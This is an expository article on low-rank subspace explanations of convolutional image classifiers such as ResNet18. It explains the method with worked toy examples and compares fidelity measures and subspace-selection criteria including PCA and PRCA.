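# Low-rank subspace explanations of convolutional image classifiers

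## What a low-rank subspace explanation is

A convolutional image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "bedroom" or "kitchen". It first reduces the picture to a few hundred numbers with no stated meaning. A low-rank subspace explanation is a method for studying such a network after training. Researchers replace the numbers with a handful of weighted combinations of them, test how often these lead to the same labels, and interpret each combination by inspecting the pictures on which it is largest. In *ELUDE*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used this method to find out what a classifier relies on beyond the visual properties that people had already labelled. Other researchers use it without any such labels.

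### One image, from pixels to label

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced a family of networks that includes the 18-layer ResNet18. Its input is a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers. The first convolutional layer slides small filters across the picture, and each later one does the same to the output of the layer before it. The last convolutional layer produces 512 feature maps, each a 7 by 7 grid that holds the strength of one learned pattern at 49 places in the picture. Average pooling then replaces each grid with its mean. The resulting list of 512 numbers is the feature vector, written f, and its entries are the features.

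The head is everything in the network after the features. In ResNet18 it is a single linear layer with 512 weights for each class. To compute a class's score, the head multiplies each feature by its weight for that class, then adds up the products and a constant. The network predicts the class with the highest score. (A final step, the softmax, turns scores into probabilities without changing which one is highest.) The ResNet18 that Ramaswamy and colleagues explained distinguishes 365 kinds of scene, so its head contains 365 × 512 = 186,880 weights.

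Those weights are easy to print, but they explain very little. Knowing that feature 217 raises the score for "bedroom" doesn't help someone who doesn't know what feature 217 responds to.

### Directions, subspaces and rank

A direction is a weighted combination of features. Applying it to an image gives one number, the image's score on that direction. A made-up network with three features and two classes can show how this works.

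Let direction *a* have weights (0.6, 0.8, 0) and direction *b* have weights (0, 0, 1). Both have length 1 and they are at right angles, which simplifies the arithmetic. An image with features (5, 10, 2) scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11 on *a* and 2 on *b*.

The subspace contains every sum of multiples of *a* and *b*, which here form a plane through the origin of a three-dimensional space. Its rank, r, is the number of independent directions in it, here 2. Adding (0.6, 0.8, 1) to the set would leave the rank at 2, because that direction is the sum of *a* and *b*. Adding (0, 1, 0) would raise the rank to 3, and the subspace would then be the whole space, so it would simplify nothing. A rank is low when it is small compared with the number of features.

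Projecting f onto the subspace means finding the point in the plane nearest to f. When the directions are perpendicular and have length 1, that point is the sum of each direction multiplied by its score: 11 × *a* + 2 × *b* = (6.6, 8.8, 2). The projection drops the rest of f, which is (−1.6, 1.2, 0).

Suppose the head's weights are (1, 1, 0) for "bedroom" and (0, 1, 2) for "kitchen". The table gives the results for this image and for a second image with features (5, 0, 2).

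| | Features | Scores on *a* and *b* | Class scores from the full features | Class scores from the projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | (5, 10, 2) | 11 and 2 | bedroom 15, kitchen 14 | bedroom 15.4, kitchen 12.8 |
| Image 2 | (5, 0, 2) | 3 and 2 | bedroom 5, kitchen 4 | bedroom 4.2, kitchen 6.4 |

The explanation computes the last column using only an image's scores on *a* and *b*. The "bedroom" score is 1.4 times the score on *a*, and the "kitchen" score is 0.8 times the score on *a* plus twice the score on *b*. The scores on *a* and *b* are enough to recover the classifier's answer for image 1 but not for image 2. An explanation's fidelity is how closely it reproduces the classifier's outputs. Researchers measure fidelity in several ways, the simplest of which is label agreement, the share of images on which the explanation and the classifier choose the same class. Here it is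 one in two.

The method is the same with 512 features. If the rows of a table U hold r directions, the r scores of an image are Uf. If the directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the projection is UᵀUf. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) write the same operation with the directions as columns in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*. There are two ways to get new class scores from the r scores. One is to rebuild an approximate f and send it through the original head, as in the example. The other, which Ramaswamy and colleagues chose, is to learn new weights that map the r scores directly to the classes.

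For a collection of n images, the first option amounts to approximating an n-by-512 table of features by the product of an n-by-r table of scores and an r-by-512 table of directions. This is still the standard set-up in recent work such as *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026). *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that k-means clustering, principal component analysis and non-negative matrix factorisation all minimise the error of this approximation, with different restrictions on the two tables.

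### Three parts, and how each can fail

Every explanation of this type has a subspace, a set of directions inside it, and an interpretation of each direction based on images. An error in any of these three parts makes the explanation wrong.

The subspace fails on image 2, where the classifier's answer is "bedroom" and the explanation's is "kitchen". Understanding *a* and *b* therefore does not explain the classifier's answer. A subspace can also include features that the classifier does not use. In the toy network, feature 2 adds the same amount to both class scores, so it never affects which class is chosen. But the two images differ only in feature 2, so a method that looked for the direction along which the images vary most would pick it. Fel and colleagues give a realistic example in which "grass" may describe a network's features for photographs of St Bernard dogs well but contribute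 little to the label "St Bernard". Chormai and colleagues raise the same worry about methods that fit directions using only the statistics of the features.

Even a correct subspace contains infinitely many sets of directions that give identical class scores, and some of them mix visual properties that a person would want to keep apart. Akash and colleagues saw something like this when they ran earlier factorisation methods on pictures of electric guitars. The same direction could highlight the guitar's body in one picture and its fretboard in the next, and no fidelity test would have detected this.

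The reading can go wrong even when the direction is good. Usually a person or a second model looks at the images with the highest scores and names what they have in common. If scores can be negative, the lowest-scoring images need to be examined too. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested such names in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*. They derived two candidate names, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat", from the images that most activated neuron 162 in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet18. They then used an image generator to produce new pictures of each and fed these to the network. The neuron's activation rate was 0.98 for the curly coats and 0.26 for the beards, although both names had seemed to fit the original images. This example concerns a single neuron, but a learned direction is named from its top images in the same way.

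Ramaswamy and colleagues warn against a related misuse, presenting a model as interpretable because the subspace has few dimensions. Even a subspace with only eight directions doesn't make the model interpretable if nobody has managed to interpret those directions.

### Heatmaps, neuron labels and compression

Three better-known techniques use the same ingredients for other purposes.

A heatmap marks the regions of one image that count towards one class. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) showed how to obtain one from a pooling layer and a linear head. The method applies the class's weights to the feature maps at each position before pooling, then enlarges the resulting grid and lays it over the image. The grid breaks down the class score exactly, because averaging and weighting can be done in either order. *Post-hoc Self-explanation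 of CNNs* (Boubekki and Clemmensen, 2026) also builds on this fact. For a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlights the round upper part and the map for "palace" highlights the flat lower part.

A heatmap shows where the evidence lies in one image, but not what about that region matters. It also combines separate reasons. Chormai and colleagues split a network's heatmap for "basketball" into four, which they interpret as the court, the players' outfits, the faces and the ball. A direction, by contrast, is fixed for the whole collection. The same 512 weights score every image, so one can rank the images by score.

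Labelling single neurons gives descriptions that hold across images. In the layer before the head, a neuron is one feature, so in the toy network it is a direction such as (1, 0, 0). Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, order the options from least to most freedom: single neurons, perpendicular directions in any orientation, directions at any angle to one another, and multi-dimensional subspaces that each stand for one concept. On this view, neuron labelling is the special case in which the network already supplies the directions.

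*Network Dissection* (2017) tests whether those ready-made directions are special by rotating the feature space at random and counting how many labelled visual concepts still line up with an axis. If every direction were equally good, the count should stay about the same, but the longer version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant drop. This favours neurons, but only over random directions. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), directions found by k-means clustering in a ResNet50 scored higher than the network's own neurons on an index of interpretability based on visual similarity. The two results are compatible, since a well-chosen direction can be better than a neuron even if an arbitrary one is probably worse. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out another weakness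 of neuron labels, which is that they do not show how much a neuron contributes to the prediction, if it contributes at all.

Compression uses the same algebra as these explanations but has little else in common with them. *Exploiting Linear Structure Within Convolutional Networks for Efficient Evaluation* (Denton, Zaremba and colleagues, 2014) replaced the weights of convolutional layers with low-rank approximations and made those layers about twice as fast, with accuracy within 1% of the original. A recent successor, *BALF* (González-Martínez, 2025), gives each layer its own rank so that the whole network stays within a limit on operations or stored weights. The saving comes from writing a table of rank P as the product of a tall table with P columns and a wide one with P rows. For the 365-class head above, the two factors hold P × (512 + 365) numbers, fewer than the original 186,880 for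 any P up to 213. A rank of 200 could satisfy an engineer, because nobody needs to know what the P intermediate numbers mean in compression, but it is too high for a person who has to study the images for each direction. A compressed network also replaces the original, whereas an explanation leaves the classifier unchanged and has to match its answers.

### Why the layer before the head

A method can look for directions at any layer, but most use the last features before the head, or the feature maps just before pooling, mainly because everything after that point is linear. In the toy network, one extra unit on direction *a* adds 1.4 to the "bedroom" score, whatever the image. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) bases its method on this linearity. The class score is the sum of the directions'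 contributions, the contribution of whatever the factorisation dropped, and a constant. For image 1, the subspace contributes 15.4 to the "bedroom" score of 15, and the dropped part contributes −0.4. At an earlier layer, the effect of a direction depends on the image, so a method can only report an average.

The head's linearity also justifies using flat subspaces. Vielhaben and colleagues argue that a linear head can only use linear structure in the features, so an explanation confined to linear structure misses nothing that the head could use. This is not guaranteed for features from earlier layers.

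The experiments mostly agree. Fel and colleagues extracted directions after each of four successive blocks of a ResNet50, for ten classes with 16,000 images each, and their quality measures generally favoured the last block. They also proved that at this layer several common ways of ranking directions by importance give the best possible order for tests that delete or insert directions one at a time, because the class score is a plain sum and the largest term matters most. Boubekki and Clemmensen's comparison is less direct, since they replaced the head of a ResNet34 with a classifier based on clusters of features. On a dataset of 200 bird species, the original network was 79.1% accurate. Clusters from the last block reached 75.2%, while clusters that also drew on the two blocks before it reached only 52.8%.

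Early layers respond mainly to edges and textures, while later layers respond mainly to object parts and whole objects, which people have words for.

An explanation computed after pooling cannot show where a pattern occurred, because f contains only the pattern's average strength over the 49 positions. Zhang and colleagues, like Akash and colleagues, therefore factorise the features at each position separately and pool afterwards. This gives each direction a map of where it is active in the picture, and because pooling is linear, the head can still turn the pooled scores into class scores.

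## Measuring how faithfully a subspace reproduces the classifier

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure fidelity. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2025) reviewed seven methods that find directions without labels and found that each was introduced with its own measure. The choice matters because the same explanation can score nearly perfectly on one measure and poorly on another.

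### Label agreement

The true labels play no part in label agreement. If the classifier mistakes a kitchen for a bedroom, a faithful explanation gives "bedroom" too.

Label agreement compares only the top class. For image 1 in the toy network, the softmax turns the classifier's scores of 15 and 14 into a probability of 0.73 for "bedroom", and the explanation's scores of 15.4 and 12.8 into 0.93. The two still count as agreeing, despite the gap in probability. Two more invented images, again with only the classes "bedroom" and "kitchen", show the problem more clearly.

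| | Classifier's probability of "bedroom" | Explanation's probability of "bedroom" | Same label? | Probability moved | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 3 | 0.99 | 0.51 | yes | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Image 4 | 0.51 | 0.99 | yes | 0.48 | 1.57 |

Label agreement is 100%, and the average probability of "bedroom" is 0.75 for both the classifier and the explanation. But on each image, almost half of the probability has moved from one class to the other, so anyone who used the explanation to find the classifier's borderline cases would pick the wrong image.

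Kumar and Ahuja took a ResNet50 that recognises 101 kinds of object and used the head's weight vectors as directions, but replaced the length of each vector with a random number between 0 and 1. The top label stayed the same on 97.5% of the images, but on average 86% of the probability moved to other classes.

Label agreement can also be misleading when class sizes are uneven. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 probe images "bedroom", 6 "attic" and 4 "jail cell". An explanation that gives "bedroom" for every image has 90% label agreement without using any features. If agreement is computed separately for each class, it is 100% for "bedroom" and 0% for the other two, with a mean of 33%. *ELUDE* reports a similar case, in which an attribute-based explanation reproduced 99% of the classifier's predictions for one scene group and none for seven others.

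A balanced test set, which Kumar and Ahuja used, also helps. Testing one class at a time does not, because a model that always gives the same answer can then score 100%. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) ran a single-class test of this kind in *FACE*, using images that a ResNet34 had classified correctly. Even on this easy test, CRAFT, an earlier method based on non-negative matrix factorisation, kept the right label for only 40% of the pictures of trains.

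### Distances between outputs

The "probability moved" in the table is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities. It runs from 0 to 1 and is easy to interpret. The more common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p holds the classifier's probabilities and q the explanation's, then

KL(p‖q) = Σ p_c ln(p_c / q_c),

where the sum runs over the classes c. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it has no upper limit. It grows fastest when the explanation gives a tiny probability to a class that the classifier considers likely. This is why image 4, where the explanation all but rules out "kitchen", scores so much worse than image 3.

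An average KL divergence is hard to judge in isolation. Pinsker's inequality helps a little, because it limits the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities to √(2 × KL). When Bhusal and colleagues checked this bound on 10,000 photographs, the mean divergence was 0.302 and the sum of differences averaged 0.532, below the limit of 0.777. A divergence of 0.3 therefore meant that about a quarter of the probability had moved to different classes. They also found classes, such as "English springer", for which factorisation methods kept the label even though the divergence was high.

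Error in the rebuilt features is a poor substitute for either distance. In the same experiments, Zhang and colleagues' factorisation method rebuilt the features more accurately than CRAFT (a mean squared error of 0.296 against 0.451) but changed the classifier's outputs more (a divergence of 0.359 against 0.240). This can happen because the head weights some feature errors heavily and cancels others.

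Comparing probabilities can also miss large errors, because the softmax shrinks the probabilities of unlikely classes to almost nothing. An explanation can match the classifier's probabilities closely by getting the predicted class right, even if its scores for the other hundred classes are badly wrong. Kumar and Ahuja therefore also report the mean absolute error of the raw class scores. However, adding 5 to every class score adds 5 to this error without changing any probability or label. Raw scores also have different scales in different networks, which rules out most comparisons of this error between networks.

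### The completeness score

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a score for whether a set of directions is sufficient. Let f be an image's features, v its scores on the directions, h the head and y the true label. Then

completeness = (max over g of P[h(g(v)) gives y] − a) / (P[h(f) gives y] − a).

The function g turns the few scores back into a full feature vector, which the original head then classifies. Yeh and colleagues used a small neural network with 500 hidden units for g and trained it to maximize the accuracy of the final labels. The denominator contains the classifier's own accuracy, and a is the accuracy of random guessing.

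Subtracting a, the accuracy of random guessing, makes completeness 0 when the explanation does no better than guessing and 1 when it matches the classifier's accuracy. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate and an explanation reaches 70%. With two equally common classes, the completeness is (0.7 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.5, whereas the plain ratio of accuracies would be a misleadingly high 0.78. With 50 equally common classes, guessing is right only 2% of the time, so the same accuracies give a completeness of 0.77.

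The completeness score applies to the set of directions as a whole. Yeh and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has several independent on-off inputs and outputs 1 when an odd number of them are on. All the inputs together have a completeness of 1, but removing any one reduces it to 0, because the missing input flips the answer half the time.

The completeness score is a flawed measure of fidelity because it counts correct labels rather than matches with the classifier. If a classifier and an explanation are each 90% accurate but make their mistakes on different images, they disagree on 20% of the images, and the completeness is still 1.

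The freedom in g is a second worry. Kumar and Ahuja tested a version of the score with random directions, one for each class, and the trained g recovered the classifier's label on 97.6% of the images. They treat this as disqualifying the score, since random directions should explain little. But the same procedure recovered only 9% of the labels from the head's own directions, even though those contain the class scores and the best possible g would recover every label. When they trained g with a different loss, the figure for random directions fell from 97.6% to 6.1%. The score therefore depends heavily on how one builds and trains g, which is reason enough not to rely on it alone.

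Kumar and Ahuja's alternative uses no training. It computes each class score by multiplying the direction scores by the importances that the method reports and adding the results, which is roughly what a reader would do with the explanation. On the 101-class network, with five directions per class, Zhang and colleagues' method kept 98.9% of the labels, but 63% of the probability moved between classes. The best of the seven methods in this comparison, a sparse autoencoder (a network that rebuilds features from a few active directions), still moved about 20%. Part of the error comes from how the methods express importance. CRAFT's importances, for instance, are shares of the variance in the output and were not designed as weights for a sum, so a subspace can keep all the relevant information and still do badly on this test.

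### Insertion and deletion

Deletion tests rank the directions by importance, then set the scores of the top k to zero, rebuild the features and send them through the head. If the ranking is right, accuracy should collapse quickly. Bhusal and colleagues summarise the collapse as the area over the accuracy curve,

deletion = (1 / (r + 1)) × Σ (accuracy₀ − accuracy_k), for k = 1 to r,

where accuracy₀ is the accuracy before any deletion. Suppose four directions take accuracy from 1.0 to 0.4, 0.2, 0 and 0. The drops are 0.6, 0.8, 1 and 1, so the deletion score is 3.4 / 5 = 0.68. Insertion runs the other way: all scores start at zero, the most important directions return one by one, and the result is the area under the accuracy curve divided by r. If accuracy climbs from 0 to 0.6, 0.9, 1 and 1, the insertion score is 0.75.

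Bhusal and colleagues count a high deletion score as good, while Fel and colleagues use the area under the deletion curve and count a low value as good.

Both tests judge the ranking and the directions together, so a bad result can come from either. Kumar and Ahuja reject both tests because setting a score to zero may not remove the property, or may disturb others, and because deletion creates feature vectors unlike those of any real image, where a non-linear network can behave unpredictably. The second objection is weaker at the layer before the head, because everything after that layer is a weighted sum whose response to any vector is known. The first objection still applies there. When every score is zero, the head outputs only its constants, so it assigns every image to the class with the largest one.

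The results also depend on the number of classes. With one method and one type of network, Bhusal and colleagues got almost the same insertion score for ImageNet's 1,000 classes as for a set of face photographs with four classes (0.969 and 0.971). The deletion score was 0.891 for ImageNet but only 0.635 for the faces. They suggest that a few directions are enough to choose among four classes, but that removing them does not fully disrupt the choice.

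### A ceiling and a floor

A label agreement of 70% means little without knowing what was possible and what was easy.

To find the ceiling, Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted a linear map from all 512 features to the classifier's labels, with no limit on rank. They used the same probe dataset as for their explanations, ADE20k, which contains about 20,000 pictures with labelled objects and was not the classifier's training data. The map matched 97.7% of predictions for a two-class scene classifier but only 78.0% for a sixteen-class one. An explanation that matches 70% of the sixteen-class model's predictions therefore reaches about nine tenths of this procedure's maximum.

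If the classifier's head is linear, a linear map can reach 100% agreement, because the head itself does. The ceiling is 22 points lower because only so much can be learned from these probe images with this fitting procedure, so more or better-balanced images might raise it. This ceiling applies only to explanations that learn new weights from the direction scores to the classes. An explanation that rebuilds the features and reuses the original head has a ceiling of exactly 100%, because at full rank the rebuilt features equal the originals.

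The floor is the agreement obtained from r random directions, with the weights from their scores to the classes fitted in the usual way. It can be surprisingly high. Each direction mixes all the features, so a few dozen may preserve much of what separates the classes, and the fitted weights will raise agreement by favoring any very common class. At r = 512 the directions almost surely span the whole space, so the floor equals the ceiling. In *ELUDE*, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that their learned subspaces scored well above random ones of equal rank.

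The ceiling and the random-subspace baseline can be combined in the same way as in the completeness score. Suppose an explanation agrees on 70% of the images, the ceiling is 78%, and a random subspace reaches 55% (an invented figure). The explanation then covers (70 − 55) / (78 − 55), or 65%, of the distance from the baseline to the ceiling. This baseline is stricter than random guessing, which would be right only about 6% of the time with sixteen equally common classes.

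### Faithfulness against understandability

In *UFO*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) aimed to measure how much fidelity an explanation loses when it becomes easier to understand. Their explanations use labelled attributes such as "bed" or "sky". A linear function maps the features to attribute values, a selection step keeps K attributes, and a second linear function maps those to the classifier's outputs.

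The paper defines three grades of faithfulness. The highest grade requires an explanation to match the classifier's full output on every possible image. Nobody can test this, so it serves only as a definition. The middle grade requires a match to the full output on the probe images, and the lowest requires a match only to the predicted class on those images.

The three grades of understandability differ in the form of the attribute values. In the most understandable grade, each value is a yes or no taken from the human labels. In the middle grade, it is a probability that the explanation computes from the features. In the least understandable grade, it can be any number. An explanation in this last grade is a low-rank subspace explanation of rank at most K whose directions must also predict attributes.

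The classifier was a ResNet18 trained on Places365, a dataset of 365 kinds of scene, and the probe dataset was again ADE20k. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained three versions of the classifier: one with two classes (indoor and outdoor), one with sixteen scene groups, and the original, for which they considered only the 20 scenes most common in the probe images. They allowed 16 attributes for the two-class model and 32 for the others. They then measured the mean Euclidean (L2) distance between the explanation's outputs and the classifier's on 3,947 test images, where a lower distance means a more faithful explanation.

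| Attribute values | Two classes, matching full outputs | Two classes, matching predictions | Sixteen classes, matching full outputs | Sixteen classes, matching predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no (most understandable) | 4.20 | 7.13 | 2.95 | 12.59 |
| Probabilities | 6.79 | 5.00 | 2.54 | 7.81 |
| Any number (least understandable) | 0.93 | 15.08 | 1.26 | 9.81 |

For the 365-class model, when the explanation matched full outputs, the distance was 4.12 with yes-or-no values and 2.20 with unrestricted numbers. When it matched predictions, the distances were 60.43 and 23.80, respectively.

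Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations become less faithful as they become more understandable, but only one of the table's four columns falls steadily from top to bottom. When explanations match full outputs, unrestricted numbers, the least understandable kind, do better than yes-or-no values, the most understandable kind, in all three models. Probabilities, which fall between the two, do worse than yes-or-no values in the two-class model (6.79 against 4.20), even though they carry finer information. The order breaks down further when explanations match predictions, and in the two-class model the least understandable kind does worst of all.

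Some of this may come from the distance measure. The Euclidean distance between two probability distributions can't exceed √2, or about 1.41, so figures such as 15.08 presumably compare raw class scores. An explanation that only has to match predictions can inflate its scores without penalty, and unrestricted attribute values make that easier. The grades also differ in their starting attributes, as well as in the form of the values, because Ramaswamy and colleagues removed correlated attributes separately for each grade. The table doesn't report the spread over repeated runs. Overall, it supports a rough trade-off between the extremes, but not a smooth one.

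### Whether matching answers mean matching information

High fidelity could mean that the classifier uses the information in the subspace, or that in the probe images this information is only correlated with what the classifier uses.

The second case can arise in the toy network, whose output never depends on feature 2. If feature 2 responds to carpets, and every bedroom but no kitchen in the probe dataset has a carpet, then an explanation with the single direction (0, 1, 0) and newly learned weights reaches 100% label agreement. For an image of a carpeted kitchen, however, the explanation predicts "bedroom" while the classifier still predicts "kitchen".

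Reusing the original head would have caught this, because the features rebuilt from that one direction are (0, feature 2, 0), and the head gives both classes the same score on them. Comparing weights would also have caught it. The explanation separates the classes along (0, 1, 0), which is at right angles to the head's direction, (1, 0, −2), the difference between its "bedroom" and "kitchen" weights. A high score with learned weights is therefore weaker evidence than the same score with the original head. Even the test with the original head depends on the probe images, because the feature components that the projection drops may vary little across those images but a lot across others.

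This appears to be a problem in real networks. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues explained one ResNet18 scene classifier with two probe datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. With ADE20k, the leading attributes for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With Pascal, they were plaything and road. They also used each dataset to learn a direction for each of 32 attributes. The directions recognised their attributes well, but the average cosine similarity between the two directions for an attribute was below 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. The classifier was the same, so the differences came from the images. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of the ADE20k ones.

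*UFO* supports the same conclusion with the probe dataset held fixed. Across its six combinations of faithfulness and understandability, any two explanations of a scene class typically shared one or two of their ten most important attributes. With yes-or-no attribute values, the top three attributes for "bedroom" were bed, building (which counted against it) and pillow when the explanation matched full outputs, and cap, buffet and saucepan when it matched predictions. These values come from human labels and are not computed from the network's features, so any agreement with the classifier is correlational by design.

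Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using probe images that resemble the classifier's training data, which makes misleading coincidences less likely but doesn't rule them out. To identify causes, they suggest generating pairs of images with and without a given property and checking whether the classifier's prediction changes.

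## Choosing the subspace: feature variance, relevance or predictions

Two subspaces of the same rank can preserve very different information, so every method needs a criterion for choosing between them. Researchers have used three criteria: how much the features vary within the subspace, how much its directions add to a class score, and how well it preserves the classifier's outputs. An invented classifier, simple enough to solve exactly, shows how much the subspaces chosen by these criteria can differ.

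The classifier has three features, f1, f2 and f3, which vary independently across images. Each follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0, and their variances are 9, 1 and 0.25. Class A's score is s = f2 + 2 × f3 and class B's score is always 0, so the classifier chooses A whenever s is positive. It ignores f1, its most variable feature. Since f2 and 2 × f3 both have variance 1, they influence the decision equally.

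### Variance

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the r perpendicular directions along which the features vary most. With the directions as the columns of a table U, an image's scores are Uᵀf. If the features have mean zero, PCA maximises

E[‖Uᵀf‖²], subject to UᵀU = I,

where E is the average over images and the constraint makes the directions perpendicular and of length 1. The squared length of f splits into a part inside the subspace and a part outside it, so the same subspace also minimises the error in the rebuilt features, E[‖f − UUᵀf‖²]. The solution consists of the eigenvectors of the features' covariance matrix with the largest eigenvalues. (An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor.)

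In the invented classifier, the principal components are the features in order of variance. The first, f1, holds 88% of the total variance but carries no information about the decision, so any rule based on it matches the classifier on half of the images. With two components, f1 and f2, the original head decides by the sign of f2 alone. For two Gaussian scores with mean zero and correlation ρ, the signs agree with probability 1 − arccos(ρ)/180°. The correlation between f2 and s is 1/√2, so arccos(ρ) is 45° and the labels agree on only 75% of the images, even though the two components keep 98% of the variance.

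Yeh and colleagues worked out when this can't happen. They proved that the first r principal components maximise a version of their completeness score that uses squared distances to the true labels in place of accuracy. The proof needs these conditions:

- The head preserves distances, so that two images are exactly as far apart in the outputs as in the features.
- The classifier gives probability 1 to the true label of every image.
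- Each image has a single feature vector, its direction scores are plain weighted sums, and a linear map rebuilds the features from them.

The argument is that PCA reconstructs the features with the smallest error, the head carries that error over to the outputs unchanged, and the outputs equal the labels. Yeh and colleagues call the assumptions "extremely stringent", and the hardest to satisfy is that the head preserves distances. A linear head that turns 512 features into 365 class scores has at least 147 independent directions along which changing the features changes no score. It can only preserve distances if the images never differ along those directions. In the invented classifier, f1 is such a direction, and the images differ along it more than along any other.

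PCA does better in practice than this example suggests. Yeh and colleagues trained a network on artificial pictures with up to 15 kinds of shape, only five of which determined the labels. Each method produced five directions, and participants looked at the ten image patches closest to each direction and picked the shape they had in common. With PCA, the eight participants found 3.9 of the five relevant shapes on average. One of PCA's directions was a mixture, with two different shapes in all ten patches. Participants found an average of 3.75 relevant shapes with k-means clustering and 3.0 with ACE, another clustering method. With Yeh and colleagues' own method, which trains the directions for completeness, every participant found all five.

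PCA probably performs respectably because training a network to separate classes tends to spread its features along the directions that separate them. If so, variance roughly indicates which directions the classifier uses, though this is not guaranteed.

### Relevance

Chormai and colleagues introduced principal relevant component analysis (PRCA), which selects a subspace by how much it contributes to the score of one chosen class instead of by variance. PRCA needs a second vector for each image, the context vector c, which records how strongly the class score responds to each feature. This vector can be the gradient of the class score, but Chormai and colleagues mostly use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network and assigns a share R_j to each feature j. The entries of c are then R_j / f_j.

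The relevance of a subspace for one image is (Uᵀf)ᵀ(Uᵀc). With a linear head and the gradient as context vector, c is the class's weight vector, and the relevance is exactly what the projected features add to the class score. PRCA maximises the average,

E[(Uᵀf)ᵀ(Uᵀc)], subject to UᵀU = I.

The solution takes five steps.

1. The relevance of one image is a single number, so it equals its own trace (the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries). Factors inside a trace can move from the end to the front, which gives fᵀUUᵀc = Tr(Uᵀc fᵀU).
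2. U is the same for every image, so the average only affects the middle: the objective is Tr(UᵀMU), with M = E[c fᵀ].
3. For any direction u, uᵀMu is a number and equals its transpose, uᵀMᵀu. Replacing M by half of Σ = E[f cᵀ + c fᵀ], which is symmetric, therefore leaves the objective unchanged.
4. A symmetric r-by-r table S of Lagrange multipliers enforces the constraint. Setting the derivative of Tr(UᵀMU) − ½ Tr((UᵀU − I)S) to zero gives ΣU = US.
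5. Rotating the directions within the subspace changes neither the subspace nor its relevance, so one can choose the rotation that makes S diagonal. Each direction then satisfies Σu = λu, which makes it an eigenvector of Σ. The objective is half the sum of the chosen eigenvalues, and the best choice is the r largest.

If c equals f, Σ is twice the average of f fᵀ, and PRCA becomes PCA without the usual subtraction of the mean.

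In the invented classifier, the context vector for class A is always w = (0, 1, 2). The features average to zero over all images, so Σ is zero too and every direction has zero relevance. Chormai and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging over the images of one class. Among the images that the classifier assigns to A, the mean feature vector is m = (0, 0.56, 0.28), and Σ = m wᵀ + w mᵀ. Its leading eigenvector is (0, 0.71, 0.71), halfway between the directions of m and w. With this one direction, PRCA ignores f1 and decides by the sign of f2 + f3. It agrees with the classifier on 90% of the images, more than PCA does with two directions.

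Adding a second PRCA direction leaves agreement at 90%. The remaining eigenvectors are f1, with eigenvalue zero, and (0, 0.71, −0.71), with a negative eigenvalue, so PRCA takes f1 next. The last direction contributes −0.14 to class A's score on average, but the classifier's exact answers cannot be recovered without it. Maximising the evidence for a class does not necessarily reproduce the decision, which also depends on evidence against the class.

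The first direction in the example has an average relevance of 1.27, more than the 1.13 of all the features together. Chormai and colleagues found the same pattern in VGG16, an older convolutional network, where the PRCA subspace had a total relevance of 13.63 and the whole layer had 11.47. In a newer network, NFNet-F0, the figures were 11.29 and 6.57. The PCA subspace had a relevance of only 1.81 in VGG16 and −2.22 in NFNet-F0, so in the newer network it contributed evidence against the correct class on balance.

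Their main test tracked the class score as they painted over patches of the image. For each class, they fitted a one-dimensional subspace to 10,000 feature vectors, taken from 20 random positions in each of 500 training images. They then computed a heatmap of the evidence that passes through the subspace and painted over 16-by-16-pixel patches in order of relevance. If the heatmap correctly marks what the network uses, the score falls quickly and the area under the score curve is small. The tests covered 50 classes of ImageNet (a collection of labelled photographs) and seven of Places365. The table gives the results with LRP, where lower is better.

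| Subspace | VGG16, first version | VGG16, second version | NFNet-F0 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | 5.97 | 4.98 | 3.75 | 3.60 |
| Random direction | 9.28 | 8.22 | 5.46 | 4.81 |
| Most relevant single feature map | 7.67 | 6.81 | 4.55 | 3.98 |
| PCA | 7.92 | 6.45 | 6.64 | 3.89 |
| PRCA | 5.36 | 4.91 | 3.84 | 3.80 |

PRCA is the best of the four one-dimensional subspaces for every network. In NFNet-F0, PCA does worse than a random direction. For the ResNet18, the gap between PRCA and PCA is only 0.09, while the largest standard error in that column is 0.42, so the test doesn't distinguish PRCA from PCA. The ResNet18 features came from the network's last block, whereas the other networks' features came from earlier layers. That fits the idea that variance and relevance converge as features approach the head, although the networks and datasets also differ.

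They repeated the test on the two VGG16s with Shapley values, another way of dividing a score among its causes. PRCA again came first, but its lead over PCA shrank to about 0.3, roughly the size of the error bars.

Patch removal tests whether a heatmap highlights the right parts of the picture, so none of these figures measures label agreement. A heatmap can highlight the right parts even if the subspace is too small to reproduce the classifier's predictions.

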